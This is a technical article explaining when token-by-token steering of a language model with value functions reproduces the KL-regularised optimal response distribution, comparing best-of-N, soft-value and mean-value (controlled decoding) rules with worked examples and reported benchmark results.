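# When token-by-token steering of a language model yields near-optimal whole responses

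## Tokens, rewards and whole-response objectives

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. It writes by drawing a short piece of text, called a token, from those probabilities, adding it to the text so far, and repeating. Token-by-token steering changes how each token is chosen. A separate function scores each possible next token by how good an outcome it is likely to lead to, and the method either makes higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn or always picks the top-scoring one. The language model itself doesn't change. Researchers call this kind of work test-time or inference-time alignment because it happens while the model is answering.

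People judge the finished answer, so a function that scores partial answers has to substitute for a judgment that nobody can make yet. Sometimes choosing token by token still produces the best possible response, or exactly the right mixture of responses. In other cases the result is exponentially worse than the best.

### Tokens and rewards

The pieces are tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Call the prompt x and the response y, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_T. At each step the model reads the prefix, which is the prompt plus the part of the response written so far, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Writing stops when the model draws a special end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities along the way:

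π_ref(y | x) = π_ref(y₁ | x) × π_ref(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π_ref(y_T | x, y₁ … y_{T−1})

The base model, π_ref, is the frozen language model to be steered. The prompt x is fixed in most of the theory, so the formulas usually omit it. A vocabulary of n tokens allows n^T responses of length T, far too many to list and compare.

A reward r(y) is a number attached to a finished response. It may record whether a proof checker accepts the response or whether a program passes its tests, two examples from Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. For qualities that no program can check, developers train a reward model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed paid labellers a Reddit post with two summaries of it and asked which was better. They then took a language model that could already summarise, gave it an extra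 output layer that produces a single number, and trained it on the comparisons (the dataset they released holds 64,832) to minimise

−log σ( r(preferred summary) − r(other summary) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gap between two scores thereby becomes a prediction of the log odds that a person prefers one summary to the other. Only gaps enter this loss. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, so the zero point is a convention, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

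Their reward model scores entire summaries and gives no reward at intermediate steps, as is usual. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, define the reward as zero for every token except the end-of-sequence token, which receives the full r(y). Rewards are set up this way largely because labellers compare complete texts, a test suite needs a program that runs, and a late "not" can reverse an answer. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that end-of-sequence rewards from human feedback, though sparse, tend to be informative and accurate.

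These rewards are still proxies. In the summarisation project, the labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. But whether r measures the right thing is a separate question from whether a steering method scores well on r, and most of the theory of steering takes r as given.

### Two goals for the whole response

The first goal is plain search: find the response with the highest reward. The second goal is a distribution over responses, one that favours high reward without straying too far from the base model. The standard measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

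KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average, over y drawn from π, of log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

The KL divergence of the steered model π from the base model is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of the response's probability under π divided by its probability under the base model. It is zero when the two models agree and infinite when π can produce a response that the base model never would. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which the base model has only two responses, a bad one with reward 0 and a good one with reward 1, each with probability one half. A steered model that always gives the good response has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69.

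The KL-regularised objective subtracts this divergence from the average reward:

J(π) = average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes departures from the base model. Alternatively, one can cap the KL divergence from the base model and maximize average reward under that cap. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the two problems are equivalent, so varying β gives the highest average reward achievable at each cap.

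Without the KL penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the top-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that it would be a problem even if r captured human preferences perfectly, because nobody would want a model that can produce only one text. They grant that in translation or summarisation one might care only about the single best output, although a full distribution still carries useful information about the model's uncertainty.

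Another reason for the KL term is that rewards can be faulty. A reward model is trained on a limited range of texts, and Stiennon and colleagues use the KL term partly to keep the steered model within that range. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a third use, which is to keep the text coherent and on topic in tasks where labellers judged only the style of a continuation.

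The objective has an explicit optimum, the target distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's responses and makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns J(π) into −β times the average of log [ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ]. The denominator equals Z · π*(y), and therefore

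J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive, so the maximum is at π = π*. Any other distribution falls short by exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*). In the toy case, the target distribution gives the good response 73% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.25. As β shrinks towards zero, the second goal approaches the first.

The penalty, unlike the reward, can be split across tokens. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) note in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* that the KL divergence between whole responses equals the expected sum of the KL divergences at the individual tokens. A steered model is thus penalised for its departures token by token but rewarded only at the end. The expectation is over prefixes that the steered model itself produces, so an early choice also affects later penalties.

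### Best-of-N

The simplest method that works on whole responses is best-of-N. It draws N complete responses independently from the base model, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. It doesn't need scores for unfinished text. In the toy case, it fails only when all N draws are bad, so it returns the good response with probability 1 − 1/2^N.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the divergence of best-of-N from the base model is at most log N − (N−1)/N. Earlier papers had treated this bound as the exact value. For N = 1,000 the bound is about 5.9, but the true divergence in the toy case never exceeds 0.69.

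As N grows, best-of-N approaches the highest reward that the base model can produce. It also does surprisingly well on the second goal, maximising reward under a KL constraint. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under strong assumptions about the language model, best-of-N and the KL-constrained optimum π* become equivalent in the limit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the best possible trade-off between reward and KL on a safety task and a summarisation task. Best-of-N came close to it, while three common training methods fell well short. At finite N, best-of-N does not match π* exactly. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a variant that picks among the candidates at random, with weights that grow with reward, and bounds its divergence from π* by a constant divided by N.

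The method requires N full generations and N reward evaluations per prompt, and, as Mudgal and colleagues point out, the user sees nothing until all N responses are complete. A large N also makes the method more likely to select a response that an imperfect reward model has overrated. On a set of school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found that accuracy first rose with N and then fell.

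A bigger problem with best-of-N is that acceptable responses can be rare. If the base model produces one with probability p, finding one takes on the order of 1/p draws, and p can shrink exponentially with length. Suppose a response consists of 30 two-way choices, all of which must be right, and the base model gets each right half the time. Then p is about one in a billion, even though making every choice correctly would require no more than doubling the probability of any single token.

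*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyzes rejection sampling, which draws whole responses from π_ref and accepts each with probability proportional to exp(r(y)/β). Accepted responses follow π*, but the running time grows with the largest ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) over whole responses. That ratio can reach 2^H for a response of H tokens, even when the corresponding ratio for each token is at most 2.

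### Committing to a token

Stepwise steering aims to collect that saving. In its sampling form, used by Mudgal and colleagues among others, it draws the next token z from

π(z | prefix) ∝ π_ref(z | prefix) · exp( s(prefix, z) / β )

where s scores the longer prefix that z would create. The greedy form always takes the token with the highest score. Either way, the work at each step covers at most one vocabulary's worth of options.

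*Tokenized Bandit for LLM Decoding and Alignment* (Shin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a decision maker who picks tokens one by one and cannot revoke any of them. In one hypothetical case, only one opening token leads to anything of value. Later tokens cannot repair a wrong first choice, and no procedure can reliably make the right one if the first step gives no hint of where each option leads. To guide that choice reliably, a token's score must therefore contain some information about what can follow it.

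The best opening token depends on the goal. If two opening tokens, A and B, are equally likely under the base model, suppose every continuation of A earns a reward of 0.6, while one in ten continuations of B earns 1 and the others earn 0. For the highest single reward, B is the right opening, provided that later steps can find the good continuation. The base model's average reward is higher after A, at 0.6 against 0.1 for B, so choosing by that average would select A. The target distribution opens with B 39% of the time when β = 1 and 85% when β = 0.1. The score that reproduces those proportions is the soft value, a kind of average that gives extra weight to high rewards.

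### Three measures of closeness

Results about near-optimal steering use three measures. One, which applies to the first goal, is the approximation ratio, the reward a method reaches divided by the best reachable reward. Shin and colleagues cite one such guarantee, that greedy choice reaches at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best value when the function it maximises never falls as the sequence grows and is submodular, meaning that additions help less when more is already there. The ratio is meaningful only if zero reward has a definite meaning, as it does for a pass rate. With a reward model trained on comparisons, adding a constant to every score changes the ratio but not the preferences. The target distribution doesn't change either, because the constant cancels against Z.

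Regret in the KL-regularised objective is the shortfall J(π*) − J(π), which equals β · KL(π ‖ π*) by the identity above. The third measure is a distance between the steered distribution and π*. It may be the same KL divergence without the factor β, or the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same set of responses.

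A guarantee in one measure does not imply a guarantee in another. In the toy case with β = 1, a method that always returns the good response has a perfect ratio of 1, but its regret is 0.31 and its total variation distance from π* is 0.27. A perfect sampler from π* has zero regret and zero distance, but its average reward gives it a ratio of only 0.73. Regret and KL divergence are more closely related, but when β is small, regret can be low even if the divergence is large. At β = 0.01, a KL divergence of 10 corresponds to a regret of only 0.1.

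The same gaps appear in published theorems. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that one of their algorithms gives most typical responses of the target π* not much less probability than π* does, but note that this does not directly imply low regret. They also construct cases in which a search designed to maximise reward earns less reward than a sampler using the same scores.

### Notation

From here on, β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the base model, so a small β means strong steering. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses η for the same quantity, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses β for its inverse.

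| Symbol in the source | Source | Meaning in terms of β |
|---|---|---|
| β | Korbak and colleagues, Beirami and colleagues, Rohatgi and colleagues | β |
| η | Zhou and colleagues | β |
| τ | Brown and colleagues | β |
| λ | Monteiro Paes and colleagues | β |
| λ | Mudgal and colleagues | 1/β |
| β | *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* | 1/β |

The meaning of "regret" also varies between papers. Huang and colleagues use it for a shortfall in true reward, with no KL term, while Shin and colleagues use it for the total shortfall over many rounds of learning from a user's feedback.

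## The value function that makes one-step steering exact

Stepwise steering produces exactly the target distribution π* if the score of each token is the soft value of the prefix it would create. This holds for any reward, base model and response length. The easiest way to see why is to work backwards from the end of the response, where there is no future left to estimate.

### Working back from the last token

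Suppose only the last token is missing. The remaining task is the whole-response problem for a single token, which is to pick the distribution over that token that maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model's next-token distribution. The solution has the same form as for whole responses, so each token z gets a probability proportional to π_ref(z | prefix) · exp(r/β), where r is the reward of the response that z completes. The maximum, written V(prefix), is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) under the base model.

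Now go back one token. Whichever token z comes next, the best possible result from there on is V(prefix, z), so V(prefix, z) takes the place that the reward had a moment ago. The same calculation gives

V(prefix) = β log Σ_z π_ref(z | prefix) · exp( V(prefix, z) / β )

with V(y) = r(y) for a finished response. Repeating the step until only the prompt is left gives every prefix a value. In reinforcement learning this recursion is known as the soft Bellman equation. It can go token by token because, as Brown and colleagues noted, the KL penalty for the whole response is the sum of the penalties at the individual tokens.

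The recursion simplifies a good deal. Dividing by β and exponentiating turns it into a plain average: exp(V/β) at a prefix equals the base model's average of exp(V/β) one token later. Averaging those averages all the way to the end leaves a single average over finished responses:

V(prefix) = β log ( average of exp(r(y)/β) over the base model's continuations of the prefix )

This is the soft value, the highest KL-regularised reward still obtainable from the prefix, counting only the penalties yet to come. Zhou and colleagues emphasise that the formula contains only the base model and the reward, not the steered model, because this means the soft value depends only on the distribution of final rewards when the base model continues from the prefix. For a pass-or-fail reward, the probability p of passing determines that distribution, and the soft value is β log(1 − p + p · exp(1/β)).

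The parameter β determines how much rare good continuations count toward the soft value. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the soft value as interpolating between the mean value, which it approaches as β grows, and the best value, which it approaches as β shrinks to zero.

### The intermediate values cancel

The exact rule for the next token is

π*(z | prefix) = π_ref(z | prefix) · exp( [ V(prefix, z) − V(prefix) ] / β )

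By the recursion, subtracting V(prefix) is exactly what makes the probabilities sum to one. To get the probability of a whole response, multiply the rule across all its tokens. The base-model factors multiply to π_ref(y). In the exponent, the value of each intermediate prefix appears twice, once with a plus sign as the result of one step and once with a minus sign as the starting point of the next, so everything cancels except the two ends. The reward r(y) remains from the last step and −V(prompt) from the first. Since exp(V(prompt)/β) is the normalising constant Z, the product is

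π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

which is the target distribution.

A case small enough to check by hand has two-letter responses, all equally likely under the base model, with β = 1:

| Response | Base probability | Reward | exp(reward) | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| AB | 0.25 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 |
| BA | 0.25 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
| BB | 0.25 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |

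After an opening A, the average of exp(r) is (1 + 7.39)/2, or about 4.19, so the soft value is 1.43. After B, the average is 2.72 and the soft value is 1. The average over all four responses is 3.46. The first token should therefore be A with probability 0.5 × 4.19/3.46, about 0.61. After A, the second token should be B with probability 0.5 × 7.39/4.19, about 0.88. When we multiply the two, the 4.19 cancels and AB has a probability of 0.53, as in the table. The mean value is 1 after either opening letter, so it is no basis for preferring A.

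*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) derives the soft Bellman equation from the chain rule of probability, without using optimal control. The chain rule turns any distribution over whole responses into a unique set of next-token distributions, whose product is the original distribution. Applying it to a distribution of the form exp(reward)/Z gives the soft Bellman equation. Generating text from left to right therefore doesn't limit which whole-response distributions a model can produce, but the next-token scores must already include any planning.

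Zhou and colleagues tested this on a task where the first step determines whether the answer is right. A star-shaped graph has d paths leading out from a central node, and the model must write out the path from a given start to a given goal. Ordinary next-token training leads the model to pick the first node at random and then follow that path to its end, which is right one time in d. Steering such a model with a learned estimate of the soft value brought it close to perfect accuracy on new graphs. Steering by the mean value worked about as well on this task. REINFORCE and RPO, two methods that retrain the model's weights, never got above one in d.

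### Where it matters that a token is simply appended

Both the simplification to a single average and the cancellation rely on the fact that the chosen token determines the next prefix, which is the old prefix with that token added to the end. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a deterministic transition, and most of the problems they study don't have it.

When the outcome of each choice is random, the value of an option is the average of V over the possible outcomes. The recursion still holds, but it takes the exponential of that average, which is not the same as the average of the exponentials. It therefore no longer reduces to a single average over the base model's continuations.

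Suppose we change the example so that after an opening A, a coin flip decides the second letter and steering can't affect it. Opening with A now gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, so its value is 1, the same as opening with B. Correct steering would therefore choose A half the time. The single-average formula would still give A a value of 1.43, and steering with it would choose A 61% of the time. Dai and Du (2026) explain in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that this kind of overestimate arises because the formula solves a problem in which the optimiser can change the coin's odds as well as the choices.

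Text from a single model avoids this difficulty. A dialogue in which a user types something halfway through would not, since the model doesn't choose the user's words. Blondel and colleagues add that a growing text never returns to an earlier prefix, so one backward pass computes every value. Problems with loops generally need repeated passes that converge on the answer.

### Sampling and always taking the top token

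The exact rule samples the next token from the adjusted probabilities rather than picking the token with the highest soft value. In the example, picking the top token at each step would produce AB every time. AB happens to have the highest reward, but the target distribution produces it only 53% of the time.

A parallel result, using a different score, holds when the goal is the single best response. The best value of a prefix is the highest reward that any continuation can reach, and greedily choosing tokens by this value always produces a top-scoring response. At each step, at least one token keeps the maximum reward within reach, and greedy choice takes such a token, so the finished response has that reward. Rohatgi and colleagues note that this works even when the search keeps only one candidate prefix at a time. However, most learned scores are made by averaging the rewards of sampled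 continuations, which can't estimate the best value because it is a maximum.

Combining the two results by choosing the token with the highest soft value carries no such guarantee. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a family of cases where this fails, and a ten-token example shows the problem. The base model writes ten random bits. A response that starts with 1 earns 0.5. A response that starts with 0 earns 1 if its last five bits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. At β = 0.18, an opening 1 has a soft value of 0.5, while an opening 0 has a soft value of about 0.40 because only one in 32 of its continuations earns the reward. Greedy choice therefore opens with 1 and earns 0.5. Sampling with the same soft values opens with 0 about 36% of the time, usually earns the full reward when it does, and averages 0.64.

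As β shrinks, the soft value approaches the best value, and in this case greedy choice succeeds once β is below about 0.15. But this threshold falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the response, so for any fixed β, greedy choice fails on long enough versions of the problem, even though every soft value is exact.

### What a deviation costs

The identity derived earlier gives the regret of any procedure as β · KL(π ‖ π*), which is zero for sampling with the exact soft value. This divergence splits across tokens in the same way as the penalty, so the regret is β times a sum over positions. Each term is the divergence of the steered next-token distribution from the exact one, averaged over the prefixes that the steered model produces, so errors at prefixes it never reaches do not add to the regret.

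In the two-letter example, AB earns more reward than any other response, but always writing it has a regret of −log 0.53, or about 0.63. Never opening with B accounts for 0.50 of this, and the second token accounts for the other 0.13. The unsteered base model has a regret of only 0.24, so with β as large as 1, leaving the model alone is better on this objective than forcing the highest-reward response.

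The divergence in the identity averages over the responses the procedure produces, so the regret can be finite even if the procedure never produces some of the target's responses, as when it always writes AB. If the two distributions were swapped, any such omission would make the divergence infinite.

### Why going token by token can be so much cheaper

Stepwise steering can save computation compared with methods that draw whole responses, and the saving is usually measured by coverage. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) call the largest ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) over all responses y the coverage coefficient, which governs the running time of rejection sampling. Token-level coverage is the largest ratio for a single token, π*(z | prefix)/π_ref(z | prefix), over all prefixes and tokens.

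The ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. In the two-letter example, AB has token ratios of 1.21 and 1.76 and a response ratio of 2.14. The difference between token and response ratios hardly matters over two tokens, but a ratio of 2 at each of H tokens gives a response ratio of 2^H. In the earlier case of 30 two-way choices, steering with exact values takes 60 evaluations, two at each step, instead of about a billion draws.

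Scoring every token in a real vocabulary at each step would be impractical. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model that Rohatgi and colleagues used in their experiments, has a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens. Rejection sampling on single tokens, with exp(V/β) in place of exp(r/β), avoids scoring them all. The number of attempts per token grows with token-level coverage, not with vocabulary size, so the total work is roughly token-level coverage times response length, up to logarithmic factors.

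The saving is exponential only when the steering is strong. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then Z is at least 1 and no response ratio can exceed exp(1/β). At β = 1 this bound is about 2.7, so rejection sampling on whole responses needs at most about 2.7 attempts on average, however long the responses are. A ratio of 2^30 requires β below 0.05. Stepwise steering is therefore most useful for responses that the base model almost never writes, which may well include correct proofs of hard theorems.

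In general, using whole-response rewards more cleverly can't close the gap. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that an algorithm without a value function must evaluate a number of rewards proportional to the response-level coverage. In their proof, the base model outputs strings of random bits, and a hidden, randomly chosen set of these strings counts as good. The base model produces a good response with probability 10/C, where C is the coverage allowed. An algorithm that evaluates fewer than C/40 responses has at least a three in four chance of seeing only zero rewards, in which case it behaves as if no good responses existed. If none existed, the target distribution would be the base model, but with the hidden set, the target puts at least 90% of its probability on good responses. The algorithm therefore can't be close to the target in both cases. Foster and colleagues prove a similar lower bound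 for algorithms that have to learn the reward from feedback.

### The cost of the exact value

The same lower bound implies that, in the worst case, computing the soft values must take about as much work as the blind search they replace. Exact steering on strings of H bits requires only 2H of these values, so if each took little work to compute from the base model and the reward, the whole procedure would take less work than the bound allows.

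Computing these values directly is infeasible for ordinary text. The backward recursion visits every possible continuation, and Blondel and colleagues describe the computation as exponential in the length of the response. With 150,000 tokens to choose from at each step, there are more than 10^51 responses of just ten tokens. Dai and Du describe the quantity as no easier to obtain than Z, which is the same average taken from the prompt. Estimating it from sampled continuations runs into the original problem again. After a correct first choice in the 30-choice case, only one continuation in about 537 million succeeds, so a few thousand samples would almost certainly all fail and wouldn't show which option was right.

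Some problems have enough structure to avoid this problem. Suppose the base model picks each letter uniformly at random from a, b and c, and we want to sample from its responses that contain no c. With k letters remaining, the chance of finishing without a c is (2/3)^k, whatever the earlier a's and b's were. This chance is the same after choosing a or b, so exact steering only requires never choosing c. Foster and colleagues treat a broader class in which the soft value is a linear function of known features of the prefix. For this class, an algorithm can learn the value in time that depends on token-level coverage. It isn't clear how often real rewards and language models come close to either case.

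Practical methods therefore score each prefix with a substitute for the soft value. Some use a rough measure of progress, and others train a network on the final rewards of sampled continuations. Zhou and colleagues fit the whole distribution of final rewards, from which they can calculate a soft value for any β. They used a 1-billion-parameter network this way to steer a 70-billion-parameter language model. The earlier methods they compare against, including the controlled decoding of Mudgal and colleagues, steer by the mean value instead.

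## Steering by the base model's average future reward

The mean value of a prefix is the average reward of the responses produced when the base model completes it. It is easier to learn than the soft value because the reward of a single sampled response is an unbiased estimate of the mean value of every prefix of that response. Mudgal and colleagues built controlled decoding on this score. With exact mean values, the method's average reward is never lower than the base model's, but it can fall arbitrarily far short of the optimum. The shortfalls measured on real tasks have been small.

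### The tokenwise objective

Write M(prefix) for the mean value. At each prefix, controlled decoding looks for the next-token distribution π that maximises

(average of M(prefix, z) over tokens z drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the divergence covers the next token only. Mudgal and colleagues subtract M(prefix) from the first term, so that the base model scores exactly zero, but this doesn't change which π is best. Their Theorem 2.1 gives the unique maximiser:

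π(z | prefix) ∝ π_ref(z | prefix) · exp( M(prefix, z) / β )

The proof uses the same rearrangement that produced the target distribution π*, but for a single token. To apply the rule, one adds M/β to the base model's log-probability for each token and samples from the result.

This is the exact rule with M in place of the soft value V. It would be optimal if only the current token could be steered and the base model wrote everything after it. But the method steers every token, so that assumption holds only at the last step. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that their formulation is "more restrictive than the sequence-level RL" behind standard fine-tuning. The restriction comes from ignoring the reward that later steering could gain and the penalty it would incur. Splitting the penalty across tokens loses nothing, so it does not contribute to the restriction.

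In the earlier two-letter example, this rule opens with A half the time instead of 61%. It then chooses the second letter correctly, because the response is complete after that letter and there is nothing left to average over. Its regret is 0.02, compared with 0.24 for the unsteered model.

### Training the scorer

Mudgal and colleagues train a network to predict M in two ways. The simpler one, CD-FUDGE, is named after the earlier method FUDGE. It samples responses from the base model, labels every prefix of a response with that response's final reward, and minimises the squared error of the predictions. A single final reward is a noisy label, but the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average reward, which is M. The gradient therefore points, on average, in the same direction as it would if the labels were the true means. This leads to a convergence theorem, which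 assumes smoothness and curvature conditions that a large neural network may not meet. The responses must come from the base model, since otherwise the network learns the average reward of continuations from another source.

The second way, CD-Q, relies on the mean value of a prefix being equal to the average of the mean values one token later, weighted by the base model's next-token probabilities. The training target for an unfinished prefix is therefore the same weighted average of the network's own predictions for all possible next prefixes. Only finished responses use the actual reward, and its effect reaches earlier prefixes over many updates. This method removes much of the sampling noise and can train on responses from any source, but its targets include the network's current errors, and training requires the base model's next-token probabilities.

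When the reward was the length of a reply, CD-FUDGE's predictions were much noisier than CD-Q's. With a reward for helpful and harmless replies, both scorers picked the reply people preferred about 63% of the time on test data, compared with 71% for the reward model they had learned from. Token-by-token steering gave a better trade-off between length and KL divergence than the fine-tuning methods Mudgal and colleagues tried, but it did little to improve helpfulness and harmlessness. Choosing among blocks of several tokens worked better.

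Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) arrived at the same rule independently in *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*. They trained the network with TD(λ), a standard reinforcement learning method that blends sampled rewards with the network's own later predictions. To save computation, they computed values only for the base model's k most probable tokens and gave every other token the average of those k values. With GPT-4 as judge, their summaries beat those from PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method for fine-tuning, about 60% of the time. They roughly tied with summaries from best-of-128, which took at least six times as much computation.

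The whole-response problem of maximising reward under a cap on KL divergence generally requires the soft value, although Han and colleagues present the mean-value rule as its solution. The mean-value formulation remains common. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) also describes steering as moving towards prefixes with higher expected future reward.

### Why it never does worse than the base model

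As the steered model writes a response, the mean value M starts at M(prompt), the base model's average reward, and ends at r(y), the reward of the finished response. The steered model's average gain over the base model is therefore the sum of the average changes in M from one token to the next. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the performance difference lemma.

If the base model chose the next token, the average change would be zero. The steered model shifts probability towards tokens with higher M, so its average change can't be negative. The exact size of the change at a given prefix is

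β · [ KL(steered ‖ base) + KL(base ‖ steered) ]

with both divergences taken over the next token. Dropping the second divergence and adding up the steps shows that average reward rises by at least β times the whole-response KL divergence from the base model. Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, prove this inequality as one step of a longer argument.

The gain in reward is therefore always at least as large as the KL penalty, so the mean-value rule also does at least as well as the base model on the KL-regularised objective. This holds for any reward, β and response length, provided the mean values are exact.

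### How far it can fall short

Zhou and colleagues give a small tree in which the mean value is higher for the worse of two first choices, left and right. Going left always gives a reward of 0.1. After going right, the base model has a 0.05 probability of picking an option with reward 1, and otherwise picks one with reward 0. The mean values are therefore 0.1 for left and 0.05 for right, although a steered model that went right could pick the option with reward 1 every time.

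The soft value of the right branch is β log(0.95 + 0.05 · exp(1/β)), which is 0.08 at β = 1 and 0.70 at β = 0.1. It overtakes the left branch's 0.1 once β falls below about 0.73. If the base model goes left or right with equal probability, the two rules behave as follows:

| Score used | β | Probability of going left | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 0.500 | 0.075 |
| Mean value | 1 | 0.512 | 0.112 |
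| Soft value | 1 | 0.504 | 0.112 |
| Mean value | 0.1 | 0.622 | 0.439 |
| Soft value | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.997 |
| Mean value | 0.01 | 0.993 | 0.106 |
| Soft value | 0.01 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

At β = 1, the mean-value and soft-value rules earn almost the same reward. At β = 0.1, the mean-value rule earns less than half as much as the soft-value rule. Most of its reward comes from the times it goes right, because the second choice is the last one and the rule makes that choice correctly. Steering harder then lowers its reward. As β shrinks to zero, the mean-value rule always goes left and earns 0.1, while the soft-value rule earns 1.

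Suppose that, in the same tree, left gives a reward of 2ε, while right gives 1 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Left's mean reward is twice right's, so in the limit of strong steering the rule chooses left and gets 2ε, although a reward of 1 was available. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, no approximation ratio above zero holds for every problem.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that the mean-value rule can end up further from the base model than the soft-value rule while earning less reward. Their theorem gives the limiting divergences as log(1/p_L) for the mean-value rule and log(1/p_R) for the soft-value rule, where p_L and p_R are the base model's probabilities of going left and right. These values count only the first choice, and picking the rare good option on the right adds log 20, or about 3, to the soft-value rule's divergence. The claim therefore holds only when the base model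 goes left less than a twentieth as often as it goes right. With equal odds, the soft-value rule ends up further from the base model, which is necessary to earn the larger reward.

Even when the mean value favours the right token, the difference can be too small to matter. In the earlier case of 30 two-way choices, with a reward of 1 for the fully correct response, the mean value is only about two billionths after a correct first choice and zero after a wrong one. At β = 0.04 that difference barely changes the odds, and steering becomes noticeable only over the last seven or eight choices. The mean-value rule therefore produces the correct response about once in 21 million attempts, while sampling from the target distribution at the same β produces it 98.5% of the time.

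### When the mean is enough

In the soft value's average of exp(r/β), split each reward r into the mean M and a deviation d. The factor exp(M/β) comes out of the average, which leaves the average of exp(d/β). If the deviations are small compared with β, this is close to 1 + variance/(2β²), because the deviations themselves average to zero. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by β gives

V ≈ M + variance / (2β)

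where the variance is that of the final reward over the base model's continuations. The soft value thus adds a bonus for uncertainty, and the bonus grows as β shrinks.

The mean is therefore enough when β is large compared with the spread of rewards. By Hoeffding's lemma, V exceeds M by at most R²/(8β), where R is the range of the rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most 0.125 at β = 1 and 0.0125 at β = 10. But a large β also makes the steering weak, and for rewards in that range, β = 10 leaves the model almost unchanged.

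The mean also suffices when the spread of future reward is about the same after every next token. Adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because normalisation cancels it. If the reward distributions after different tokens differ only by a shift, the two rules agree exactly at any β. If the distributions differ in other ways but have equal variances, the rules agree approximately as long as the expansion holds.

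The tree meets neither condition when β is small. The variance is zero on the left branch and 0.0475 on the right. At β = 1 the formula gives 0.074 for the right branch, close to the true value of 0.082. At β = 0.1 it gives 0.29, while the true value is 0.70, because a deviation of nearly 1 is large relative to β. At such small β, the rare large reward dominates the true value, so the variance isn't enough to estimate it.

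Low variance also explains why both scores succeeded on the star-graph task described earlier. The base model follows whichever path it starts on, so once it has written the first node, the final reward is almost certain and the two values are nearly equal.

### Measured differences

Zhou and colleagues' own method, Q♯, learns the distribution of final rewards. On pass-or-fail tasks, this only requires estimating p, the probability that the base model goes on to pass. Other rewards require a histogram. Q♯ also changes where the training prefixes come from. It starts a response with the current steered model, switches to the base model at a random point, and labels the later prefixes with the final reward. It then adds these examples to the training data and retrains the network. Because the base model still finishes every response, the quantity to learn stays the same, but the network now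 trains on the kinds of prefixes that steering produces.

They prove that the resulting model approaches the optimum as the amount of data grows, provided the network can represent the true reward distributions. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound contains a factor that can reach exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. This factor is smaller when the base model already has a good chance of passing.

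The main experiments use GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, and 500 problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. The steered models are Meta's Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have 8 billion parameters each, and the scorer has 1 billion. Accuracy is the percentage of problems solved with a single sampled answer.

| Model and test | Base accuracy | Mean value | Soft value | KL, mean value | KL, soft value |
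|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The soft value scores higher in every row, but only by 0.6 points on GSM8K and by 2.2 and 1.4 points on MATH. These gaps are much smaller than in the tree, where the rule built on the mean lost more than half of the reward at β = 0.1. The difference is clearer in KL divergence, which the soft value cuts by half or more.

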